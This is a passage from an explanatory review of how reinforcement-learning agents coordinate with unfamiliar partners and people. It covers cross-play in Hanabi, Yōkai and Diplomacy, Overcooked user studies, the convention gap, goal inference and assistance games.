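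The own-policy model can also fail when a programmer has written it into the code. SmartBot, a hand-written Hanabi program, infers what cards it holds as if everyone else played by SmartBot's rules. With other partners, it can be left with no possible colour and number for a card in its hand. When Bard and colleagues paired it with their trained agents, SmartBot crashed in every game because its partners made moves that its code did not allow for. Simple fixes stopped the crashes, but the pair then scored zero.

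More recent methods have almost closed the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in Hanabi. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) lists the best published two-player scores as 24.48 in self-play and 24.47 in cross-play. Forkel and colleagues achieved both with their bonus for random play. Ruhdorfer and colleagues wanted to know whether such methods would also work in another game.

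### Knowing when to stop in Yōkai

They chose Yōkai, a cooperative card game in which players sort face-down cards into groups of the same colour. In the smallest version, two players share nine cards in three colours. On each turn, a player secretly looks at two cards, moves one card, and then either turns over a hint card or places one on the table. A hint card may show several colours, and it doesn't have to be truthful.

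Instead of taking a turn, a player can declare the cards sorted. Each hint card still face down then earns 5 points, while each one placed correctly earns only 1. A pair that uses all four hints correctly scores 4, and the theoretical maximum is 20. If the cards are not sorted, the pair loses the game and gets none of these points. To score well, a player has to make this declaration before seeing every card and trust what the partner's moves imply. If your partner looks at two cards and puts one next to a card you know is blue, the moved card is probably blue too.

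An agent trained with its own copies draws conclusions that depend on how it assumes its partner behaves. Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained 12 agents through self-play, and they averaged 7.5 points with their own copies and 1.6 with each other. When playing with their copies, the agents stopped early in 89% of games and won 92% of those. When playing with each other, they stopped early in 35% of games and won half of those. Forgetting doesn't explain the drop, because the program kept showing the agents the cards they had looked at.

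Ruhdorfer and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the colours of the cards from the agents' internal states. The classifiers were less accurate when an agent played with a partner trained separately. Some of that decline could be because the classifiers were trained only on self-play games. But it also fits with the agents' poor judgement about when to stop, as they seem to have misread what their partners' moves meant.

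Methods that had nearly closed the gap in Hanabi left a large one in Yōkai. Agents trained with the bonus for random play, for instance, scored 7.5 points in self-play and 4.1 in cross-play. Chirra and colleagues have since reached 7.3 across runs, using programs written by a language model.

### Seven-player Diplomacy

Bakhtin and colleagues' program DORA beat top players at two-player Diplomacy. It also learned the full seven-player game without human data. To test how well an agent plays with unfamiliar agents, Bakhtin and colleagues put one copy of it in a game with six copies of another agent. The seven players' scores add up to 100%, so an equal share is 14.3%.

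One of the other agents was SearchBot, which learned from human games and also looks ahead before it moves. The results were:

| One copy of | Against six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

A difference in strength alone can't explain the results between DORA and SearchBot. If DORA were stronger, it should have scored above an equal share of 14.3% among six SearchBots, and if it were weaker, SearchBot should have scored above that among six DORAs, but neither did. The two DORA runs are an even cleaner comparison because they used the same training method. One run may have been stronger than the other, but that can't explain why each fell far below an equal share as the outsider.

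The rules for support orders in Diplomacy help explain why these agents fail with partners trained separately. An army usually can't take a province from a defending army of equal strength without support from a second army. The second army's order must name the exact move the first army makes, or the support has no effect.

Suppose two allies each have an army next to two enemy provinces, east and west, and each province has one defender. They have four workable plans, because either ally can attack either province while the other supports the attack. Each plan is stable because the attack fails if only one ally changes orders. Two players from the same training run can learn to pick the same plan every time. If two players from different runs had each learned one of the four at random, their orders would match only one time in four. A real turn involves many more units and possible orders,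 and six copies that share habits can keep helping each other while the outsider's orders fail.

Playing skill still helps. Against six copies of DipNet, a weaker program that imitates people without looking ahead, DORA scored 22.8%, well above an equal share. But SearchBot scored 49.4% in the same position, apparently because its style of play was better suited than DORA's to opponents trained on human games.

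Bakhtin and colleagues also tested whether more self-play would help an agent that started from human games. The agent scored 36.3% against six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates, but only 28.4% after 300,000. The additional self-play made it worse at playing with outsiders, probably because it drifted from the human habits it had started with.

### What the tests show without any people

The partners in all these failures were other trained agents, with the same reaction times and similar skill, and in most of the tests they came from the same training program. So when a self-play agent does badly with a person, the person's mistakes may be only part of the reason.

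A low cross-play score indicates a problem with the training method, but individual agents may still work well with a given group of partners by luck. If everyone in an office kitchen walks clockwise, about half of the cooks trained by self-play will have learned to do the same and will fit in perfectly. The designer can't tell which half without finding out how the people walk.

A high score between runs doesn't guarantee success with people either; Chirra and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient. Rainbow's runs agreed largely because the agent could remember so little, and that doesn't make their shared strategy one that a person would expect. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) showed that even methods designed to avoid arbitrary choices can leave some.

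People also have ways of coordinating that these tests leave out. Hu and colleagues cite the economist Thomas Schelling's question about where to look for a friend you have lost in New York City. People can often agree on a place without talking, because they know which landmarks stand out to everyone. The levers in Hu and colleagues' game have no labels, so players can use only the payoffs to coordinate. If the levers were numbered, two people might well both pull number 1, and an agent that pulled the 0.9 lever when paired with one of them would get nothing.

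## What happened when self-play agents were paired with people?

In Carroll and colleagues' kitchen game, self-play agents scored lower with people than agents trained with an imitation of people. The researchers ran the comparison first with programs standing in for people and then with 60 real people, and the difference was smaller with the real people.

### Building a stand-in for a person

The researchers first recorded pairs of people playing together, hired through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each game lasted about 1,200 time steps. They dropped games that ended early or in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could earn alone.

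| Kitchen | What makes it hard | Games kept | Lowest score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Cooks easily bump into each other | 16 | 220 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook's side suits different jobs | 17 | 280 |
| Coordination Ring | Cooks circling the ring can block each other | 16 | 150 |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a soup alone | 12 | 160 |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter beats carrying them round | 15 | 180 |

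For each kitchen, Carroll and colleagues randomly split the games into two groups and used behaviour cloning to train a model that imitated people on each group. They used the first model, called BC, to train agents and kept the second, called the human proxy, for testing. This ensured that agents designed for people had not practised with the same model they would be tested with.

The imitations were crude. They chose actions from 64 hand-picked features, such as the relative position of the nearest onion, and sometimes got stuck walking into each other. Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made an imitation act at random after three steps in the same place. In the first three kitchens, most of the imitations, when paired with copies of themselves, scored about as well as an average person, but they did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

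*Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) suggests that the game may also have run too fast for the people in the recordings to react. If so, the models trained to imitate them copied rushed play. Researchers still rely on this small set of recordings. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), the model that stood in for people in Forced Coordination learned from three recorded trials.

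### Agents with and without a model of people

Carroll and colleagues trained one agent by ordinary self-play and another by population-based training. In the second method, three agents practised in every pairing, and the program repeatedly replaced the weakest with a copy of the best, using slightly different training settings. One might expect practising with several partners to make an agent more flexible.

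They also built a joint planner, which needed no training. At each step it calculated a near-optimal plan for both cooks, took the first action in its own part, observed what its partner had done, and replanned for both.

The human-aware agent trained with BC as its partner instead of a copy of itself. An agent that trained with BC from the start usually learned to let BC earn the points, so in four of the five kitchens training began with self-play and gradually switched to BC.

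Each agent then played 100 games of 400 time steps with the human proxy for each of five training runs. BC was also tested as an agent. The self-play and population-trained agents scored extremely well with partners like themselves, but with the proxy they had difficulty matching even BC's score. The human-aware agent did better than both.

The joint planner also did much worse with the proxy than with a copy of itself. It could run in only two of the kitchens because it needed so much computation. Much of the drop in performance seemed to come from planning for a partner who moves optimally, when people play much more slowly.

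Replanning after every step doesn't solve this. In the earlier example, the person goes for a plate, but the best joint plan is for them to add the missing onion and for the agent to serve the finished soup. After the person's first step towards the plate, the planner recalculates from the new positions. The person is only one step further from the onions, so the best plan may well be the same. The agent then keeps walking towards the dishes, and its plan still depends on the person turning round.

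The plan may not change until the person is holding a plate, and by then the agent has wasted several steps. The planner uses the person's current location but not what they tend to do. With a model that gave a high probability to "fetch a plate", the agent could have gone for the onion straight away.

### How much of the loss is due to human error?

A low score with a person could mean that the person is a slow cook. To separate that from the agent's failings, Carroll and colleagues trained a "gold standard" agent directly with the human proxy. Its score shows roughly how well an agent can do with the proxy when it knows in advance who its partner will be.

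Write $S$ for the self-play agent, $H$ for the proxy, $G$ for the gold-standard agent, and $J$ for a pair's expected score. The self-play agent's total loss then splits into two parts:

$$J(S,S) - J(S,H) = \underbrace{[J(S,S) - J(G,H)]}_{\text{partner's limits}} + \underbrace{[J(G,H) - J(S,H)]}_{\text{agent's poor fit}}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two self-play agents score 200 together. With the proxy, the gold-standard agent scores 150 and the self-play agent scores 90. Of the 110 points lost, 50 are due to the proxy's limits, and a better-prepared agent could have earned the other 60 with the same partner.

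In the experiment, the gold-standard agent usually scored less than a self-play pair, so human error lowered scores somewhat. But the self-play agent scored far below the gold standard, so human error can't explain the whole loss. We can only estimate roughly how much of the loss came from human error, because reinforcement learning doesn't always find the best policy. In one seat of Asymmetric Advantages, a team that included the proxy beat a pair of self-play agents, so self-play can't have reached the best possible score there.

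The second part of the loss may also have more than one cause. Self-play agents in Asymmetric Advantages used only the top pot, while people used both. An agent would wait for a soup from the top pot while its partner filled the bottom one. The agent may have wrongly expected its partner to use the top pot, or it may never have learned what to do when the bottom one was in use.

Carroll and colleagues considered whether practising with BC helps only because BC behaves more randomly than a self-play partner and so exposes the agent to more situations. They thought this unlikely, because population-based training should also broaden an agent's experience but didn't solve the problem. The joint planner also did badly with the proxy, even though it can plan from any situation.

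That reply now looks weaker than it did in 2019. Gessler and colleagues nearly closed the gap between separately trained programs in Forced Coordination just by varying the starting positions, though the partners were programs rather than people. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues had already examined whether varied training partners can prepare an agent for people.

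### Sixty people in the kitchen

For the user study, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person played in all five kitchens with one type of agent: self-play, population-trained or human-aware. Each game lasted 400 time steps.

The human-aware agent did better than both other agents in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. In Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one starting position of Asymmetric Advantages, people scored higher with it than with each other. It did less well in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where BC imitated people poorly.

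Scores differed by type of agent ($F(2,224) = 6.49$, $p < .01$). In follow-up comparisons, the human-aware agent scored higher than the self-play agent ($p = .01$) and the population-trained agent ($p < .01$).

These figures leave out 41 games. Some had broken recordings, and in many others the person seemed to be testing the agent, for example by getting in its way, instead of trying to cook. With the uncooperative games included, the overall result was $F(2,250) = 4.10$. Carroll and colleagues report this as $p < .01$, but an $F$ of 4.10 with those degrees of freedom corresponds to a $p$ of about .018. The advantage over population-based training is fairly secure, but the advantage over plain self-play narrowly missed the usual significance threshold in this analysis ($p = .06$), so it depends partly on which games are included.

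One likely reason for the weaker effect is that people adapt to the agent, while the proxy can only repeat its habits. In Coordination Ring, a self-play agent usually tried to walk in one particular direction for each part of the job, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way. In Cramped Room, it kept trying to deliver soup by going right and then down, even when someone was standing in the corner it had to pass through. People worked this out and stayed clear.

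This adaptation mainly helped the self-play agents, because people had to work around them. The human-aware agent was already more flexible. When carrying onions, it tended to adapt to the route the person had chosen, but when carrying a plate, it took the shorter path even if someone was in the way. It couldn't learn to take advantage of people's adaptability because the BC model it trained with never adapted.

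The simulation also probably made the human-aware agent look better than it would with real people. BC and the proxy were the same kind of program and learned from the same group of people, so BC was probably more like the proxy than like any individual person. The simulation and user study also aren't exactly comparable, because Carroll and colleagues improved their training settings after the user study and reran only the simulations.

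When a person steps aside for an agent that won't yield, the score understates how much the agent misunderstands the person. A more direct test is to measure how well the agent's own policy predicts the person's actions. Cross-entropy does this by averaging $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the action the person took. Guessing evenly among the six actions gives a loss of $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$ per action, and confident mistakes give much larger losses. Carroll and colleagues had to treat probabilities below 0.001 as 0.001 to keep the calculation stable, and even then each such mistake gives a loss of about 6.9.

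*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) reports that self-play and population-trained policies predicted people poorly, while both imitation models did reasonably well. In three Overcooked kitchens, the self-play model predicted people no better than random guessing. So the agent's own policy described people badly, even when they earned a decent score with the agent.

### Why a wrong human model can be worse than none

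A model of people doesn't always help. Carroll and colleagues also built a planner that used a human model to predict its partner's moves. When its partner was the proxy, the planner did well using the proxy itself as the model but very badly using BC, because the two cooks got stuck.

To keep the calculations manageable, the planner assumed that its partner would always take the action the model rated most probable. The proxy also played without randomness in these tests. Suppose the two meet in a narrow passage. BC predicts that the partner will step aside, so the planner waits, but the proxy waits too. Since nothing in the kitchen has changed, BC's prediction and the proxy's choice stay the same, and the two remain stuck for the rest of the game.

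The planner ignores its failed predictions. The pair could have escaped if it had accounted for its partner staying put three times in a row, or if either cook had occasionally moved at random. So this result shows the danger of relying completely on a single predicted action. An imperfect human model can still be useful, since the human-aware agent also learned from BC and did well with both the proxy and people.

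### Similar scores in Hanabi, but a clear favourite

People playing Hanabi can't work around a stubborn partner, because they depend on its hints to know what cards they hold. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared two AI partners for people. One was trained with Other-Play, Hu and colleagues' method, which discourages private codes by randomly relabelling the colours during training. The other was SmartBot, the hand-written program that crashed when Bard and colleagues paired it with their trained agents.

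Siu and colleagues expected the learned agent to score higher and be more popular. Each of their 29 participants played three games with one agent and three with the other, without knowing which was which, and the order varied between participants. Participants rated each game on a seven-point scale and compared the two agents at the end.

Scores rose by about 5 points from the first set of three games to the second, probably because people were learning, but they didn't differ significantly between the agents ($p = 0.709$). Participants still favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight questions in the final comparison, including which agent they trusted more, which they understood more and which was the better player. One complained of the learned agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Opinions were split only on mental workload, and comments suggested that the learned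 agent was sometimes less work only because participants had given up on it.

The strongest evidence that score and preference can come apart is from people who did well with the learned agent. Three participants reached 24 points out of 25 in a game with it, and all three gave the most extreme possible answer in favour of SmartBot. Their totals over three games were:

| Participant | With the learned agent | With SmartBot |
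|---|---|---|
| 6 | 57 | 28 |
| 19 | 68 | 48 |
| 20 | 70 | 35 |

The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated the learned agent much lower than the 10 novices did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is difficult with an unpredictable partner. Experts also have firmer expectations of what a hint should mean, which an unfamiliar partner is more likely to violate.

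With only 29 people, the study can't establish that the two agents score equally well. Of the five participants whose scores differed most between the agents, four did better with the learned one. Other-Play is also designed to work with strangers, so the study doesn't measure how people get on with plain self-play agents. Siu and colleagues collected some scores for those from earlier work:

| Agent | With own copy | With other programs | With people |
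|---|---|---|---|
| SAD+AUX, trained by self-play | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| Intentional AI, hand-written | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |

The earlier studies used different partners and different decks, so small differences between these numbers mean little. But the self-play agent scored less than half as much with people as with other programs, which suggests that cross-play is not a good substitute for human trials. Intentional AI chooses its hints by reasoning about what it wants its partner to do. It played poorly with a copy of itself, but did about as well with people as Other-Play did.

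### Should an agent aim for a high score or a happy partner?

These agents learn to maximise the team's score, which measures how well the team did its job but doesn't show who did the work. A person may have spent the whole game compensating for the agent, as people did in Cramped Room, and may not want to do it again. In a real workplace, people can often refuse to use a system, and then the score it could have achieved doesn't matter.

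Preference is also a flawed measure. People may prefer a familiar style to an effective one, as participant 20 seems to have done, giving up 35 points. Their preferences may also change with practice, and three games give them little time to learn a partner's habits.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger Hanabi experiment, in which 241 people rated SmartBot and Other-Play about equally. The 2021 participants had preferred SmartBot, perhaps partly because most of them were experienced players. In the larger experiment, the correlation between a game's score and the person's rating of the teamwork was only 0.35, and it fell to 0.20 when the agent that played at random was excluded. At 0.20, score accounts for about 4% of the variation in the ratings.

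Researchers have to ask people whether they like working with an agent. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires for this purpose, using data that include 94 people who played Hanabi with a person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. But neither a score nor a rating shows directly whether the partners understood each other's actions, since a high score could come from very cautious play and a low rating could reflect a few unlucky cards.

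### The convention gap

In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) look for signs of such understanding in the record of a Hanabi game. When a player plays a card, the hints so far and the visible cards give an exact probability that the card won't fit on the stacks. If players fail much less often than these probabilities predict, they probably learned something from their partners' choices beyond the literal content of the hints.

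Suppose hints have narrowed a card down to red or blue and to a number from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. The deck contains two copies of each 2, 3 and 4 and one copy of each 5. The player can see one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3 in the partner's hand and the discard pile, as well as the blue 2 and blue 3 already on the stack. That leaves these copies unseen:

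| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue | 1 | 0 | **2** | 1 |

The card could be any of eight copies, and the three in bold would fit. If the hints place no limits on the other cards in the hand, the probability of failure is

$$\hat p = \frac{8-3}{8} = \frac{5}{8}.$$

A player who takes the hints literally would expect playing the card to fail 62.5% of the time. But the partner can see that the card is a blue 4 and may have given the hint because it was ready to play. A player who understands this can play the card with much more confidence.

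The convention gap is the average predicted probability of failure minus the observed failure rate:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat p_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of cards played and $y_i$ is 1 if card $i$ failed and 0 if it fitted. If people failed on only 10% of plays like the one above, the gap for those plays would be 52.5 percentage points.

Fukushima and colleagues calculated it for recorded games between people, recorded games between people and programs, and their own simulations of seven rule-based programs in every pairing:

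| Who played the cards | Plays | Predicted failure | Observed failure | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with programs | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Programs with programs | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

People who played together made plays that would have looked reckless on a literal reading, but nearly all of those plays succeeded. On the same turns, the card with the lowest literal probability of failure would have failed 15.6% of the time, three times as often as the card they chose.

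The result for pairs of programs is less informative because about 82% of their plays were certain to succeed, and on those plays the gap had to be zero whatever the partner was trying to convey. The slightly negative average comes mainly from one program, Flawed, which plays cards that are unlikely to succeed. The three groups also differ in more than who was playing. The human pairs came from hanab.live, whose community publishes a system of conventions, so they probably rely on conventions more than casual players do. The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge builds its stand-ins for people from games played on the same site.

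Comparing people's games with different programs is fairer, because the experiment randomly assigned the program in each game. Outer gives hints that add information, without accounting for what its partner will do with them. Intentional chooses hints to prompt a particular action, and Full also interprets the person's hints as attempts to prompt an action.

| Program | Predicted failure of people's plays | Observed failure | Gap in percentage points |
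|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |

People made about equally risky plays with all three programs but failed twice as often with Outer. The difference also appeared when Fukushima and colleagues compared the same person's games with different programs, so better players being paired with Full does not fully explain it. Two very active participants made 53% of the plays, but leaving them out hardly changes the difference.

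A mismatch seems to show up most clearly in cards that no hint had pointed to. In human pairs, such cards failed 22% of the time, compared with a predicted 69%. When people played such cards with a program as partner, the cards failed 84% of the time, compared with a predicted 72%. One possible explanation is that people read a meaning into the program's choices that wasn't there, perhaps because they assumed it gave hints for the same reasons they would. A failure rate above the prediction can't prove this, because it doesn't show why a player chose a card.

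The gap also doesn't measure how much information passed between partners, or how well they played. Fukushima and colleagues proved that it approaches zero over many games if the deck is fairly shuffled, the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content, and the player uses only what the game has revealed. A lasting gap means at least one of these conditions fails. In recorded games, the cause could be players chatting outside the game.

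Programs can have a large gap too. Off-Belief Learning is a training method that produces a series of agents. The first level learns to interpret its partner's past moves as if they had been random, so it takes hints almost literally. Each higher level interprets past moves as if the level below had made them. Fukushima and colleagues had each level play 1,000 games with its own copy:

| Level | Predicted failure | Observed failure | Gap in percentage points |
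|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

Judging by literal content alone, the higher levels took more risks than the first, but they failed less often, much as people do with each other. Agents trained by this method were also among the best rated in the experiment with 241 people. But a designer can't tell whether people will understand an agent by comparing how often it fails with a copy of itself to how often the literal content predicts it will fail. Two self-play agents that use "blue" to mean "play your second card" would also fail less often than predicted, but a person who joined them wouldn't know what "blue" meant.

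## What if the other agent has a different role or different information?

An agent can use its own policy as a model of another agent only if the policy produces sensible actions from the other agent's position. It does in the ring-shaped kitchen, because the two cooks have the same six actions and can swap places without changing the game. This approach is harder to use if the other agent has different abilities, does a job the first agent has never done, or knows something the first agent doesn't.

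### What swapping places requires

*Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2022) shows when all the agents in a cooperative game can share a single policy without lowering the best possible score. The agents must have the same actions available. The rules must treat them alike, so that if two agents swap positions and actions, they also swap what happens to them next and their rewards. Each agent must also see the world from its own point of view, so that after a swap each sees what the other saw before. An example is a team that must spread out over a set of landmarks, where each agent sees the landmarks and its teammates relative to its own position.

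Without that point of view, sharing a policy can be disastrous. Suppose an even number of agents, $N$, each choose 0 or 1 once, and the team earns a point only if the first half choose 0 and the second half choose 1. Agents with separate policies can earn the point every time. If they all run the same policy and can't tell which half they are in, each chooses 1 with the same probability $p$, and the team succeeds with probability

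$$p^{N/2}(1-p)^{N/2} \leq \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^N.$$

With ten agents, that is less than one in a thousand. (Chen and colleagues give the limit as $1/2^{N-1}$, which is correct if the reverse arrangement also earns the point.)

The proof shows that a good shared policy exists, but it doesn't show that a stranger will follow it. Inferring goals also requires assuming that the other agent pursues a given goal the way the first agent would. Two cooks may want the same thing even if one fetches a dish long before the soup is ready and the other fetches it at the last moment.

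When the two agents can take different actions, one agent's policy can't describe everything the other might do. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) paired a simulated robot that had 9 types of action with a simulated person who had 14. Only the person could clean objects, fill them or switch them on. A robot that used its own policy to predict the person would give these actions a probability of zero.

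When the roles differ, the agent may have the actions the other role needs but no practice in using them, like a cook who has only worked on one side of a divided kitchen. Its training score depends only on what its policy does in its own role, so training does not favor either of two policies that differ only in the other role.

Robots that work with people also make different mistakes in different roles. *HABIT* (2026) reports that robots sharing a job with a person often started the next step before the person had finished theirs. Robots working alongside a person mostly failed by colliding with them, while robots directed by a person mostly failed by misreading gestures. Robots trained on recordings of people and robots working together collided with people and misread gestures less often than those trained on recordings of robots alone.

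Language models have a similar problem in conversation. Developers train chat assistants to write the assistant's half, but researchers often test them by asking another assistant to play the user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that assistants play users badly, and that better assistants are worse at it. Assistants playing users tend to be clear and cooperative, while real users reveal what they want bit by bit and put little effort into typing.

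Naous and colleagues then trained a model to play the user, using the users' messages from 343,951 real conversations. They measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. On users' messages from a different collection, their model had a perplexity of 7.4, compared with 36.3 for an assistant model of the same size. An assistant's score also depended on which model played the user. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 74.6% on coding and maths conversations when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% with the trained user model. Part of that drop could come from the user model being vaguer than real people.

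### Inferring a partner's goal by swapping inputs

Self Other-Modeling, the method of Raileanu and colleagues, builds the swap into the program. Each agent has a neural network with three inputs: the state as the agent sees it, the agent's own goal, and its guess about the other agent's goal. The network returns a probability for each action. To interpret the other agent's last move, the agent uses the same network but enters the state from the other's position and exchanges the two goals:

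$$\text{acting: } \pi_\theta(a \mid s_{\text{self}}, z_{\text{self}}, \tilde z_{\text{other}}) \qquad \text{interpreting: } \pi_\theta(a \mid s_{\text{other}}, \tilde z_{\text{other}}, z_{\text{self}})$$

Here $z$ is a goal, the tilde marks a guess, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The guess starts out spread evenly over a fixed list of possible goals. After the other agent moves, the agent calculates how probable its own policy makes that move, and shifts the guess in the direction that makes the move more probable:

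$$\tilde z_{\text{other}} \leftarrow \tilde z_{\text{other}} + \eta\, \nabla_{\tilde z_{\text{other}}} \ln \pi_\theta(a_{\text{other}} \mid s_{\text{other}}, \tilde z_{\text{other}}, z_{\text{self}}).$$

The number $\eta$ sets the size of each shift. The agent usually makes ten shifts per move and then acts on whichever goal looks most likely. The weights change only after the game, through ordinary reinforcement learning.

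The formula also assumes that the other agent already knows the first agent's goal. When the network stands in for the other agent, its third input should be the other agent's guess about that goal, but Self Other-Modeling enters the true goal.

Raileanu and colleagues compared the method with three alternatives. One agent had no model of the other, one learned to predict the other's next action as an extra output of its own network, and one used a separate network for those predictions. They also tested an agent that was told the other's goal, to see how much perfect knowledge of that goal would help.

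In the coin game, two agents have 20 steps to collect coins of three colours from a grid. Each agent has a goal colour that the other can't see. Both earn the square of the number of coins collected in each goal colour, minus the square of the number in the third colour. An agent that doesn't know its partner's colour can safely collect only coins of its own colour. The Self Other-Modeling agents earned more than all three alternatives and collected clearly more coins of their partner's colour than of the third. The alternatives collected those two colours equally often, even though the ones with a prediction model guessed the partner's next action correctly about half the time.

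In the competitive recipe game, each agent needs three items, and the recipes overlap so that only one agent can finish. For example, one agent may need two stars and the other one star, when the grid has only two stars. Self Other-Modeling won about 75–80% of games against the alternatives, which won 15–20%. It lost clearly to the agent that knew its opponent's goal.

The door game requires its two agents to take different roles. Each has a goal behind one of five doors, and a door stays open only while someone stands on its switch at the far side of the room. Both agents are rewarded when either reaches its own goal, so one of them has to give up its own goal, work out which door the other is heading for and stand on that door's switch. Raileanu and colleagues drew the two players from a pool of five and hid their identities, so that no agent could specialise in one role.

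Self Other-Modeling still did best on average in the door game, but by a smaller margin than in the coin and recipe games. An agent has to learn both jobs before it can use its own policy to model a partner doing the other job. It also needed more steps to identify the partner's goal than in the other two games, where 80% of the correct inferences came within five steps.

The advantage shrank when the roles differed, but the games differ in too many other ways to show that the roles were the cause. The door game also doesn't test how an agent does with a partner whose job it has never done, since every agent practised both jobs. All the partners were trained agents, not people.

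The fixed list of goals is another limit, as Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that an agent should predict different things in different games, such as the next move in rock-paper-scissors and positions further ahead in chess. Their agent learns separate predictions of its opponent's actions and observations, future states, and its own future rewards, and learns how much weight to give each. It matched or beat earlier methods in several games without using its own policy as a model of its opponent.

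### When only the person knows the goal

A person who wants help from a robot usually knows what they want, while the robot has to work it out. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game in which both players receive the same reward but only the person knows what earns it. Researchers now call it an assistance game. The robot starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates them as it watches the person.

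In one of their examples, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that only the person knows. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so that staples are worth slightly more:

| Person makes | Value | Robot then makes | Value | Total |
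|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

A person who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would infer that they prefer staples, but not how slightly, and would make 90 staples. If the person instead makes one of each, they lose 0.02 but gain 4.10 from the robot's better choice. Teaching the robot this way is worthwhile whenever both $92\theta$ and $92(1-\theta)$ are below 51, that is, when $\theta$ is between about 0.446 and 0.554.

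The best solution to an assistance game is therefore a pair of policies, one for the robot and one for the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that this pair shows what the two could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before the person learned the goal, but they call programming both players this way "clearly infeasible in reality". A robot that follows its half of the solution expects the person to follow the other half, much as a self-play agent expects its partner to act like a copy of itself. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets both players learn over repeated rounds, but it too supplies algorithms for both the person and the assistant.

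### Is it safer to assume that people are teaching?

A robot that can't program the person has to decide how to interpret their actions. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares a literal robot, which assumes that the person simply pursues the goal, with a pedagogic robot, which assumes that the person chooses actions to teach it.

Suppose a robot watches someone cross a park and wants to know whether walking on the grass is allowed. It already knows that the pavement is fine. If grass is allowed, a person who isn't thinking about the robot takes either route equally often, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. The person takes the pavement. Starting from even odds, a literal robot, which assumes the person isn't teaching, concludes that there is still a one in three chance that grass is allowed. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person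 is teaching, concludes that grass is forbidden, which is far too strong a conclusion if the person wasn't teaching.

Milli and Dragan prove that one of these mistakes is never worse than the other. Let $H_0$ be a person who simply pursues the goal and $R_0$ the literal robot, which is the best response to $H_0$. Let $H_1$ be a person who teaches $R_0$, and $R_1$ the pedagogic robot, which is the best response to $H_1$. If $U$ is the score that both players share, then

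$$U(H_1,R_1) \geq U(H_1,R_0) \geq U(H_0,R_0) \geq U(H_0,R_1).$$

The outer inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to the person it expects. The middle one holds because $H_1$ has adapted to the literal robot, so it does at least as well with that robot as $H_0$ does. A literal robot that meets a teacher therefore scores at least as high as a pedagogic robot that meets someone who isn't teaching.

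This gives the literal robot the better worst case, but it isn't necessarily better on average. If the four scores were 10, 5, 5 and 4, the literal robot would lose 5 points by misreading a teacher, while the pedagogic robot would lose only 1 by misreading someone who isn't teaching. Which robot does better on average would then depend on how many people teach.

Milli and Dragan also used recordings of 60 people from an earlier experiment. Each person crossed a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or deducted points, so there were $2^3 = 8$ possible sets of rules. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others also earned a bonus based on how well another person did after watching them. The robots had to guess the rules from the routes.

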